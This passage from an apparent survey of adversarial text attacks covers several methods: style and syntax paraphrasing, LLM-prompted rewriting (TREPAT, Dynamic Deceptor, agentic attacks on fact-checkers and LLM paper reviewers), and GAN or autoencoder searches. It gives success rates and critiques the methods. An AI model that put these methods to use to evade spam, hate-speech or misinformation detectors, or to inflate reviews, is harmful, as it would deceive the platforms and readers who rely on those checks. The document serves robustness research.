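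Crowd workers gave the original label to 77.1 percent of SCPN's successful review rewrites and 68.1 percent of the back-translated ones. When Iyyer and colleagues added SCPN paraphrases to the training data, the share of broken examples fell from 41.8 to 31.4 percent, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. They tested the retrained model only against the templates used in its training.

### Rewriting in another style

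In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) present StyleAdv, which rewrites the input in the styles of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics. It uses an existing system called STRAP, whose developers paraphrased text in many styles into plain English and then trained one GPT-2 model per style to turn the plain versions back into the originals. StyleAdv sends each rewrite to the target. If several fool it, StyleAdv returns the one closest to the input by embedding similarity. If none do, it changes the random seed and tries again, up to 50 queries.

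In one example, a review of a film about "hell houses" says "it's an eye-opener". Four of the five versions add praise by calling it a "great eye-opener", and the target still labels them positive. The tweet version begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about", and the target labels it negative. All five omit the word "houses".

With the same limit of 50 queries, StyleAdv succeeded against BERT on 91.5 percent of movie reviews, compared with 52.8 percent for SCPN. The rates were 58.4 and 33.0 percent on news articles, and 51.3 and 6.6 percent on hate speech. Qi and colleagues suspect that the abusive words in hate speech reveal the label and are hard to paraphrase. StyleAdv's movie reviews were also more fluent, with a perplexity of 229 compared with 553 for SCPN's.

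Three annotators judged each of 200 successful movie-review rewrites per attack. By majority vote, only 49.5 percent of StyleAdv's rewrites kept the original sentiment, compared with 43 percent of SCPN's. If that rate holds for all of StyleAdv's successes, it produced a valid adversarial example for about 45 percent of the reviews, rather than 91.5 percent.

SCPN's 43 percent is also far below the 77.1 percent that Iyyer and colleagues reported on similar reviews. Readers answered slightly different questions in the two studies, but the stronger target may explain much of the gap, because a better classifier makes fewer mistakes on good paraphrases and detects more of the bad ones. In the invented example above, raising the classifier's accuracy from 83 percent (about that of the LSTM) to 92 percent (about that of BERT) lowers the share of valid successes from 65 to 44 percent.

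### Style transfer compared with word edits

Qi and colleagues compared StyleAdv only with other sentence-level attacks. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, compared it with edits to words and characters, though against an unusual target. They used large language models to review research papers, and the attacks tried to raise the scores. For the sentences that each attack changed, they measured the number of changed characters relative to sentence length, and the similarity to the original by BERTScore:

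| Attack | What it changes | Characters changed | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | Punctuation | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| DeepWordBug | Spelling | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| TextFooler | Words | 7.6% | 0.99 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 13.6% | 0.98 |
| StyleAdv (Bible style) | Whole sentences | 131.2% | 0.86 |

StyleAdv's rate exceeds 100 percent because the number of inserted, deleted and substituted characters can be larger than the average length of the two sentences. By both measures, StyleAdv changes the original much more than the word edits do.

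As with GBDA, edits with high similarity scores could still change the meaning. In one example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses a technical claim. TextFooler changed "The model" to "The paragon". StyleAdv's version of the same sentence mostly added filler such as "a variety of".

StyleAdv's larger changes did not make it more successful than TextFooler, but it needed fewer queries. On one set of conference papers, StyleAdv succeeded on 82 to 92 percent, depending on the reviewing model, with an average of 25 to 32 queries. TextFooler succeeded on 85 to 92 percent with an average of 47 to 58. An attack succeeded if it raised the sum of eight scores by at least one point, and each attack kept the best result from dozens of tries. A language model can score the same paper slightly differently on different runs, and Lin and colleagues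 report no control in which the model rescored the unedited paper equally often, so some of these successes may be due to chance.

They also showed 31 graduate students pairs of papers, one clean and one altered. Those who answered identified the altered paper 73 percent of the time when it came from StyleAdv and 50 percent of the time when it came from BERT-Attack, which is no better than guessing. StyleAdv used biblical prose, which is unusual in a machine-learning paper, and a more academic style might have been harder to spot.

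### Prompting a language model for rewrites

A large language model can paraphrase on request, so an attacker no longer needs a special network for syntax or style. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, found that these rewrites often changed more than necessary. Their attack, TREPAT, therefore breaks each one into smaller changes. In their example, the model rewrites "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", which TREPAT splits into three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease".

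TREPAT then applies the changes one at a time in a beam search, keeping the five versions that most reduce the target's confidence in its original label. If the changes run out, it asks the language model to rewrite the best version so far. The search needs access to the target's confidence scores. The language models were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and none was clearly best. Asking for a change of style worked better than asking for a paraphrase. Informal rewrites were best for news and encyclopedia text, and formal ones for tweets.

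Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text, roughly in line with estimates of how many posts social media sites accept from a user in a day. The table gives the share of texts for which each attack changed a BERT classifier's label:

| Texts | Average length | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in news | 24 words | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
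| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Twitter threads | 320 words | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| News articles | 709 words | 0.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

BERT-Attack fails on long articles because ranking the words uses up its 50 queries before it changes anything. When it ranked the words randomly, it changed the label of 11.0 percent of the news articles. At 250 queries, BeamAttack, which replaces words, overtook TREPAT. Whole rewrites changed more labels than separate changes on all four kinds of text, but they were less similar to the original. On the propaganda texts, their similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for separate changes.

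Two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the best competing attack for each task and target. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT 64 to 75 percent of the time for preserving meaning, but only 40 to 59 percent of the time for naturalness. A preference for TREPAT does not show that its rewrite was valid, especially since some of the competing attacks were poor. For example, BERT-Attack altered the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 American film by changing the year to 1987, which made it false. TREPAT's version, "american 1986 american movie", is clumsy but still true.

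### "From Insight to Exploit"

TREPAT makes little use of a language model's ability to follow instructions. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built a system called Dynamic Deceptor around that ability. It needs only labels from the target, and a single language model plays four roles under different prompts:

1. A reasoning model explains why the target might have labelled the text as it did, for instance because a message contains "free offer".
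2. A "red" model turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting this particular text.
3. An attacking model follows the instructions.
4. A similarity checker scores the rewrite against the original from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds if the target's label is wrong and the similarity score is at least 7 with GPT-4o, or 6 with Llama-3-70B. Otherwise, the reasoning and red models use the result to revise the instructions, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor, a version that uses less compute, drops these two roles and tells the attacking model whether it fooled the target and passed the similarity check.

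Sultana and colleagues tested both on 100 to 300 texts per dataset. In these tests the same model served as attacker and target, and the success rates were:

| Texts | Dynamic, GPT-4o | Static, GPT-4o | Dynamic, Llama | Static, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
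| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

PromptAttack, an earlier method that gives a language model fixed instructions such as adding typos or swapping synonyms, never exceeded a 1.2 percent success rate. When GPT-4o attacked Llama, the dynamic version succeeded on 48 to 93 percent of texts. The dynamic version cost about 7 cents per text on GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for the static version. Stronger models have since replaced both targets.

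Many of these successes are probably not adversarial examples. One tweet rated a woman out of ten and called her "this bitch". The red model had instructions to remove any hateful or offensive language and make the tweet respectful, and the attack changed the phrase to "this person". A classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be right. Another rewrite replaced the false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee with a different claim, that he "supported" it. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive, and that spam often lost its links and phone numbers. They did not ask readers to label the rewrites.

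They present it as a strength that the rewrites also fooled other classifiers, including 100 percent of the time on the hateful tweets, but the classifiers would also change their labels if the rewriting had removed the hateful content.

The similarity checker did not prevent this. Llama gave high scores to static rewrites that kept only fragments of the original. The average cosine similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder was between 0.46 and 0.65 for GPT-4o's rewrites on four of the datasets, and 0.10 for Llama's rewrites of hateful tweets. Sultana and colleagues reply that cosine similarity is itself unreliable. In their example, a sentence calling a project "a complete success" and one calling it "a complete failure" had a cosine similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o rated their similarity 1 out of 10. GPT-4o can evidently detect a reversal of meaning, but this does not show that it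 notices when an insult has been softened.

### Prompts that change with the target's answers

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompted agents to attack fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. One agent rewrites the claim and the other revises the first agent's instructions. The attack is limited to ten queries and receives only true-or-false answers from the target. Each rewrite must also pass automatic checks that it is similar to the original claim, is coherent and makes the same core assertion.

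The attack succeeded on 20 to 40 percent of claims against three systems based on large language models, and on 97 percent against an older system that finds evidence by matching words. Word- and character-level attacks reached at most 3.9 percent on the three newer systems, but they need confidence scores, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on substitute models. Without the agent that revises the instructions, the attack still succeeded on 15 to 36 percent of claims, so most of its success came from the rewriting model rather than the revisions.

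The method can be written in two lines. At round $t$, the language model $M$ writes a rewrite $\tilde{x}^{(t)}$ of the claim $x$ under instructions $I^{(t)}$, and then writes new instructions in view of the test results $c^{(t)}$:

$$\tilde{x}^{(t)} \sim P_M\big(\cdot \mid I^{(t)}, x\big), \qquad I^{(t+1)} \sim P_M\big(\cdot \mid I^{(t)}, x, \tilde{x}^{(t)}, c^{(t)}\big).$$

$M$ stays fixed while the instructions change from round to round. Dynamic Deceptor works the same way. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three prompted models and human attackers try to fool a lie-detection classifier, and the models also receive earlier attempts and the classifier's feedback through the prompt. SCPN and StyleAdv use the target's outputs even less, only to choose among finished rewrites. Iyyer and colleagues suggested using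 the target to guide the choice of templates, but left this to future work.

An attacker who has fooled the target a thousand times still starts the next text with the same model and opening instructions, and still pays 7 cents for it. The model may also rarely write the kind of sentence that fools a particular target. If only one rewrite in 1,000 would work, 50 independent tries would find one about 5 percent of the time. A better prompt can improve those odds for one text, while training can improve them for every text that follows.

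## Searching the hidden space of a sentence GAN

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator on ordinary sentences without using the target model, so it learned to write plausible sentences rather than misleading ones. The attack then searches the generator's hidden (or latent) space, the set of 100-number vectors from which it writes sentences. Instead of editing words, the search makes small changes to a vector and has the generator write a whole new sentence from the result, looking for one that changes the target's answer. This requires only the labels the target outputs.

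### GANs and Wasserstein GANs

The generator is one of the two networks in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It turns random noise into imitations of the training data, and the second network, called the discriminator or critic, learns to tell the imitations from real data. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make its output harder to tell from real data. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.

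The original GAN was hard to train. Suppose that all the real data lie at 0 on a line and the generator puts all its output at 3. A good discriminator separates the two perfectly, and would still do so if the output moved to 2, so the generator gets little sign that it has improved. A Wasserstein GAN instead measures how far the generated data would have to move to match the real data. In this example the distance is 3, and it falls to 2 when the output moves. The training problem is

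$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[C_\omega(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[C_\omega(G_\theta(z))\big],$$

where $x$ is real data, $z$ is noise, $G_\theta$ is the generator and $C_\omega$ is the critic, which gives each item a score. The critic learns to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated items, and the generator learns to close it.

The widest possible gap equals the distance between the real and generated data only if the critic's scores for any two items differ by no more than the distance between those items. Under that limit, the critic in the example can score the real data at most 3 points above the generated data. Without it, the critic could widen the gap forever by using bigger numbers. A crude way to impose the limit is to clip the critic's weights to a small range, and a later version penalises steep changes in the score.

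### A GAN that works on codes instead of words

In an image GAN, the gradient of the critic's score passes back through the pixels to the generator, but it can't pass back through a choice of words. Some text GANs get around this with the Gumbel-softmax and others with reinforcement learning. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by applying the GAN to vectors instead of words.

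An autoencoder is an encoder-decoder model trained to reproduce its own input. The encoder $E$ compresses a sentence into a vector called a code, and the decoder $D$ writes the sentence back out. The adversarially regularised autoencoder, or ARAE, adds a generator that turns noise into codes and a critic that compares these with the codes of real sentences. Each round of training has three steps:

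1. Train the encoder and decoder to reproduce real sentences.
2. Train the critic to score the codes of real sentences above generated codes.
3. Train the encoder and the generator to close that gap.

The third step also adjusts the encoder, so the real and generated codes move towards each other. After training, the decoder can turn any generated code into a sentence.

The generator helps prevent mode collapse, in which a model keeps repeating a few outputs. When the researchers removed the generator and matched the codes directly to a fixed normal distribution, the model produced the same sentences over and over. They measured the effect by training a language model on generated sentences and computing its perplexity on real ones. The perplexity was 980 after training on sentences from the collapsed model, 82 after training on sentences from ARAE, and 27 after training on real sentences.

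Training against the critic also makes the codes smoother, so that similar strings of words get similar codes, but the decoder reproduces sentences less accurately. On intact sentences, ARAE's reconstruction error was 2.19, about twice the plain autoencoder's 1.06. ARAE did better only on scrambled input. After four word swaps, its error in recovering the original sentence was 7.47, compared with the autoencoder's 9.97. Given a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", ARAE wrote a natural but different sentence, "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine".

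### From a sentence back to noise

Zhao, Dua and Singh trained an ARAE on sentences of up to ten words from SNLI, a corpus of 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Their generator turns a noise vector $z$ of 100 numbers into a code of 300. An attack starts from an existing sentence, so they also needed a way back from its code to a noise vector. They trained another network for this, the inverter $I_\gamma$, after the rest was finished:

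$$\min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_x \big\| G(I_\gamma(E(x))) - E(x) \big\| + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(z,\, I_\gamma(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term is small if converting a real sentence's code to noise and back gives nearly the same code. The second term compares noise with the result of converting it to a code and back, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. This second term encourages the inverter's output to follow the normal distribution used for the generator's input.

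For an input $x$, the search starts at $z' = I(E(x))$. The adversarial example is the sentence decoded from the nearest noise vector that changes the target's prediction:

$$x^* = D(G(z^*)), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - z'\| \;\;\text{such that}\;\; f\big(D(G(\tilde z))\big) \neq f(x).$$

This definition doesn't use correct labels, so the method works on unlabelled text. But the method would also find "adversarial examples" for a perfect classifier, because the search would move outwards until it reached a sentence whose correct answer was different.

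### Two ways to search

The first method, iterative stochastic search, works outwards from $z'$ in shells. It draws 100 random vectors at distances between 0 and 0.01 from $z'$, decodes each into a sentence and sends the sentences to the target. If none changes the prediction, it draws 100 more between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. At the first shell where any sentence changes the prediction, it returns the successful sentence whose vector is closest to $z'$. Finding an example at distance 0.29 would therefore take 29 rounds, or 2,900 queries.

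Hybrid shrinking search starts wide and narrows. It samples the whole region out to some upper limit, and if it finds a changed prediction, the distance of the closest one becomes the new limit. If it finds none, it concentrates the next samples in the outer half of the region. Here is a run with invented numbers and a starting limit of 1.0:

| Round | Distances sampled | Closest success | Next region |
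|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.00 | 0.62 | 0 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.34 | 0 to 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.34 | None | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.29 | 0 to 0.29 |

If the next rounds find nothing, the search halves the region five more times, until it is thinner than 0.01. This stage then ends after nine rounds, or 900 queries. The search next tries a few thin shells closer to the centre, in case it missed something there. Zhao, Dua and Singh found that hybrid search was about four times faster than the first method and gave similar results.

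Both searches rely on random samples, which are sparse in 100 dimensions, so the distance they return may be larger than the true minimum. The first method also stops only when it succeeds, so its success rate would be close to 100 percent and useless for comparison with TextFooler. The study reports distances instead.

### Distance as a measure of robustness

In the main text experiment, the attack rewrote the second sentence of SNLI pairs and left the first unchanged. It ran hybrid search on 1,260 test sentences against three classifiers:

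| Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean distance | Share of sentences where its distance was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM, which also uses a parse of the sentence | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

More accurate classifiers needed larger changes, and Zhao, Dua and Singh conclude that the distance can help evaluate a classifier without labelled data. Three classifiers are weak evidence for this in text, although the same pattern held for 80 classifiers of handwritten digits. A large distance also does not guarantee high accuracy. A classifier that gave every pair the same label would never change its prediction, so its distance would be infinite, but its accuracy would be about one in three.

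### Does a nearby vector give a similar meaning?

The method assumes that a small step in the hidden space makes a small change in meaning, but nothing in the training measures meaning. The autoencoder learns to reproduce words, and the critic compares distributions of codes. The effect shows in the study's samples, where small changes to the vector for "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" gave both "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant". Both are close to the original in wording, but the second is far from it in meaning.

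In one attacked pair, the first sentence describes a man grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. Against the LSTM, the search returned "The person is walking a dog", a reasonable paraphrase that the LSTM wrongly took to follow from the first sentence. Against the TreeLSTM, it returned "A man is winning a race", and the prediction changed to neutral. The correct answer is arguably still contradiction, since a man at a grill is not winning a race. If so, the TreeLSTM made a real mistake, but on a new sentence rather than a paraphrase of the old one.

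In another pair, a man walks among large trees, and the second sentence says that he is lost in the woods. The correct answer is neutral. The TreeLSTM's prediction changed to contradiction when the second sentence became "The man is lost in a bed", which most readers would also call a contradiction. According to the study's table, the simplest classifier's prediction changed from contradiction to neutral when "in the woods" became "at the woods", so it was wrong about the original and right about the rewrite. This still counts as an adversarial example because the definition requires only that the prediction change.

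These steps were short compared with typical distances in the space. The mean distance for the TreeLSTM was 0.26, while two vectors of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution are typically about 14 apart. Either small steps in this space change a sentence's meaning a lot, or the inverter maps real sentences into a small part of it. The inverter and decoder can also lose some of the original sentence before the search begins.

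Donahue and Rumshisky (2018), in *Adversarial Text Generation Without Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same problem in a similar GAN trained on two million sentences from books. As they moved in a straight line through its noise space, the output changed directly from "They sat on captain" to "He looked at her". They suggested that a network mapping sentences back to noise might make the space smoother. Zhao, Dua and Singh used such a network, but their space still had such jumps.

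They also ran a small pilot with human readers, using 20 sentence pairs and collecting four responses to each question:

| Readers' judgement | Rewrites against the LSTM | Rewrites against the TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Good grammar | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Similarity to the source sentence | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Each figure appears to be based on 80 answers, so the 0.58 is uncertain by about 11 points either way, and by more if readers tended to agree about the same sentence. The grammar scores are good for a text GAN of that period. The similarity scores are lowest against the best classifier, whose robustness is the hardest to test by other means. Nobody asked the readers to label the rewritten pairs, so the pilot does not measure whether the rewrites preserved the labels.

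Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that large steps in the hidden space can change the correct class, as can gradient attacks on images when $\epsilon$ is large. But an image attacker can choose an $\epsilon$ in advance that is small enough that people can't see the change. Neither of the paper's two searches has a distance limit that tests with readers have shown to preserve the correct class.

### Probing Google Translate

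The same generator and inverter produced inputs for Google Translate's English-to-German system in October 2017. Because a translation has no label to change, the search used a probing function, a pass-or-fail test of each translation. One probe checked whether "stehen" ("stand") appeared in the German. With this probe, the search changed "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" into "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google translated correctly. Zhao, Dua and Singh say that examples like this reveal no weakness, though they might help a language learner.

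A second probe searched for two-verb English sentences whose German translations left out one of the verbs. It found "She is cooking dressed for a wedding", which was translated as "Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit" ("She cooks for a wedding"). This is a real error even though the original sentence was about cooking in a dress, because the probe compares each translation with the rewritten sentence, not the original. The hidden space works better for generating varied, mostly grammatical test sentences than for paraphrasing. The study gives individual examples but doesn't report how often the probe succeeded.

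### The missing comparison with word edits

The original text experiments did not compare the method with any edit-based attack. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* later listed the method's success rate on SNLI as 69.6 percent, just below the 70.0 percent of a genetic word-swapping attack. The 69.6 percent figure is probably a mistake, because 69.60 percent is the LSTM's test accuracy in the original study.

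Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, a library of 15 attacks, provide a direct comparison. They ran the attacks against a BERT classifier on sentences from movie reviews:

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity (USE) | Perplexity | Queries | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN search | 41% | 0.26 | 512 | 2 | 0.6 |
| SCPN | 68% | 0.56 | 432 | 11 | 3.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 87% | 0.86 | 796 | 52 | 2.4 |
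| TextFooler | 90% | 0.87 | 621 | 131 | 5.8 |

The GAN search was fast and its sentences were more fluent than TextFooler's, but it succeeded less than half as often and kept far less of the meaning. Only an attack that swaps in lookalike characters had a lower similarity score. The average of two queries cannot be a full count, because the search draws 100 candidates per round. The library either counted each batch as one query or ran a much shorter search, which would lower the success rate.

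*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) used the same library on 20 public classifiers and also found that the GAN attack was among the weaker ones, while TextFooler and another synonym attack were the strongest. However, the test sentences came from English reviews, and some of the classifiers were built for Japanese or Spanish text.

### Later searches through hidden spaces

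Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, address both the blind sampling and the loss of meaning. They replace the GAN with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each sentence as a small cloud of vectors instead of a single point. Theirs has BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. Their attack uses the target's confidence scores to learn which way to move. In each of up to 50 rounds, it draws 20 shifts $\delta_i$ around a mean $\mu$, decodes the shifted vectors and computes a loss for each resulting sentence $x_i$:

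$$\mathcal{L}(x_i) = \max\Big\{0,\; \log F_y(x_i) - \max_{k \neq y} \log F_k(x_i)\Big\} + \lambda\big(1 - R(x, x_i)\big).$$

Here $F_k$ is the target's confidence in label $k$, $y$ is the correct label and $R$ is BERTScore. The first term reaches zero once the target is more confident in a wrong label than in $y$, and the second penalises lost meaning. The attack then moves $\mu$ towards the shifts with low losses. It needs no gradients from the target, but it can take 1,000 queries per text.

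Against BERT, the success rates were as follows, with USE similarity in brackets:

| Texts | Moraffah and Liu | GAN search | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 81.2% (0.72) | 70.2% (0.62) | 63.4% (0.58) |
| IMDB reviews | 62.2% (0.65) | 44.6% (0.51) | 38.2% (0.44) |
| Yelp reviews | 66.9% (0.71) | 38.6% (0.48) | 48.2% (0.45) |

Much of the gain came from using confidence scores. When Moraffah and Liu restricted their own attack to using only labels, its success rate on IMDB reviews fell to 45.9 percent, barely above that of the GAN search. They attribute the GAN's lower similarity to unstable training, which can cause a slight change in the vector to alter the sentence drastically. They did not ask human readers to check the rewrites.

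They compare their attack with word edits only on the number of queries. TextFooler's earlier results against BERT on IMDB reviews imply a success rate of about 85 percent, with a similar number of queries. The test conditions differed, but TextFooler's rate is more than 20 points higher, so success rate is no reason to prefer the hidden-space search.

An attacker with white-box access can follow gradients through the hidden space instead of sampling it. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) encodes a text as a vector, applies an image-style gradient attack to the vector and decodes the result. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) uses gradients to search the noise space of an ARAE for a short, fluent phrase that misleads the classifier when placed in front of many texts. The original text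 stays intact, so the phrase doesn't have to paraphrase it, but it must not change the correct label.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, also offer a continuous space to search, and attacks on image classifiers often use them. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) list 18 papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers but only four on attacks against text or language models. Only one of the four, an early method, attacks text classifiers through their embedding space, and its abstract gives no success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published successor that uses the newer diffusion models built for discrete text.

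## Training a generator on gradients from the target

The GAN in the previous section learned nothing from the classifiers it attacked, so every new text needed a new search. An attacker with white-box access can include the target model in the generator's training. The generator writes a text, the target's gradient shows which changes would raise the target's error, and training updates the generator's weights to make those changes more likely. GBDA also follows the target's gradient, but it adjusts a table of scores for one text and then discards the table, while a trained generator can apply what it learned to any later text.

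### How the gradient reaches the generator

As in GBDA, no gradient can pass through the choice of a word, so during training the target receives a "soft word", the average of all the word embeddings weighted by the generator's probabilities. If $P$ is the table of probabilities and $E$ is the target's embedding table, the target receives $W = PE$. Its own weights stay fixed, and the chain rule carries its loss $J$ back to the generator's weights $\theta$:

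$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial W}\cdot\frac{\partial W}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial \theta}.$$

Text diffusion models can also learn through soft words. *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing real words during training would give a score that can be used to evaluate the model but not to train it.

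The embeddings from the HotFlip example can illustrate one training step. Suppose the generator gives "film" a probability of 0.7, "movie" 0.2 and "flick" 0.1, and the gradient at this position is again (0.5, −1.0). The dot product of each embedding with the gradient, $v$, is 0.3, 0.0 and 0.9, and the average weighted by probability, $\mu$, is 0.3. The derivative of the loss with respect to a word's score is $p(v - \mu)$, which is 0 for "film", −0.06 for "movie" and +0.06 for "flick". To raise the target's loss, the step changes the generator's weights to make "flick" more likely and "movie" less likely. The same weights also affect what the generator produces for other sentences.

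Most of these generators add Gumbel-softmax noise so that they try different words during training. But the finished generator has to output real words, and a mixture of words that fools the target may no longer fool it once real words replace the mixture.

### A conditional autoencoder with a discriminator for each class

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, used a conditional variational autoencoder as their generator. Its encoder turns a text into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the model draws a code from the cloud of vectors that these describe:

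$$z = \mu + \sigma \circ \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

"Conditional" means that the decoder writes a text from both $z$ and $c_k$, an embedding of a class (here positive or negative).

The autoencoder has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards reproducing the input. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so the decoder can also generate text from a random draw. Decoders of this type tend to ignore $z$ and predict each word from only the words before it. Ren and colleagues counter this by gradually raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder.

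The adversarial loss is low when the target gives the generated text a chosen wrong label $y_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{target}(y_t)\big].$$

These two losses do nothing to make a text requested as positive read as positive to a person. Ren and colleagues therefore train a discriminator $D_k$ for each class $k$, which learns to tell real texts of that class from texts that the generator wrote for it:

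$$\mathcal{L}^{k}_{disc} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_k}\big[\log D_k(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim X'_k}\big[\log(1 - D_k(x'))\big].$$

A single discriminator for all reviews might accept a "positive" text that reads like a real negative review. The discriminator for positive reviews can learn to reject it. The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{joint} = \mathcal{L}_{VAE} + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \sum_{k}\mathcal{L}^{k}_{disc},$$

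where $\phi$ sets the strength of the attack. The published sum skips the first class, which would leave out one of the two discriminators and is probably a slip. Ren and colleagues first train the autoencoder and the target, a convolutional text classifier, on their own. They then freeze the target and train the other parts in turns, with the discriminators raising $\mathcal{L}_{disc}$ and the generator lowering $\mathcal{L}_{joint}$.

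### Rewriting a text or writing one from scratch

To rewrite a review, the trained model encodes it and decodes the result with the review's correct label. To write from scratch, the model draws a random $z$ and decodes it with the class the attacker requests. This text has no original whose meaning it must preserve, so label preservation can only mean that readers agree with the requested class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) had proposed such "unrestricted" examples for images, found by searching the hidden space of a class-conditional GAN.

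The success rate also has a different meaning when texts are written from scratch. It is the share of generated texts that the target assigns a label other than the requested one, so a poor generator can raise its success rate by writing text that does not fit the requested label. With $\phi = 0$, when nothing in the training aimed to fool the target, 10.3 percent of the texts modelled on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 20.1 percent of those modelled on IMDB reviews still counted as successes.

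A generator that writes from scratch can produce any number of texts. Ren and colleagues generated a million and found that more than 70 percent were unique, but they used a loose test that counted a text as unique unless another generated text contained at least 80 percent of its four-word sequences.

### What happens without the discriminators

Ren and colleagues also trained the generator without discriminators. They measured fluency with a language model trained on the same reviews, and judged validity by reading 100 texts per setting:

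| Reviews | Discriminators | Success rate | Log-loss per word | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |

Removing the discriminators slightly raises the success rate but makes fewer of the examples valid. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to make the target label a "positive" text negative is to add a few negative words, such as "bad". This greatly lowers the adversarial loss and raises the reconstruction loss only a little, but the text may then really be negative, which makes the target's label correct. If the validity figures apply only to successful texts, the Rotten Tomatoes generator produced about 68 valid examples per 100 texts with discriminators and 14 without.

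The paper's "perplexity" is log-loss, because its formula leaves out the exponential. Assuming natural logarithms, the true perplexities on Rotten Tomatoes are about 16 with discriminators and 1,500 without, so the discriminators were also the main reason the text stayed fluent.

*MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) reports a similar decline in a generator that writes reader comments under news articles to mislead fake-news detectors. When the generator was trained only to fool the detector, its writing style soon worsened as its attacks became more successful, and it ended in mode collapse. Le and colleagues prevented this with a discriminator for style and a loss that kept the comments on topic. Preserving the label is easier in their setting because a new comment does not change whether the article is true.

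### How fluent are the rewrites?

Both example rewrites from Ren and colleagues contain grammatical errors, though they describe their rewrites as meaningful and fluent, unlike TextBugger's misspellings. In one, "read the novel" became "love the book", which they say still makes sense, but the rewritten review begins "I love the book some years ago" and later includes "when i read this movie i was cared it". In the other, the description of two actors changes from "are good" sparring partners to "is magnificent sparring partners", and tension that "keeps you in your seat" becomes tension that "makes you feel your seat".

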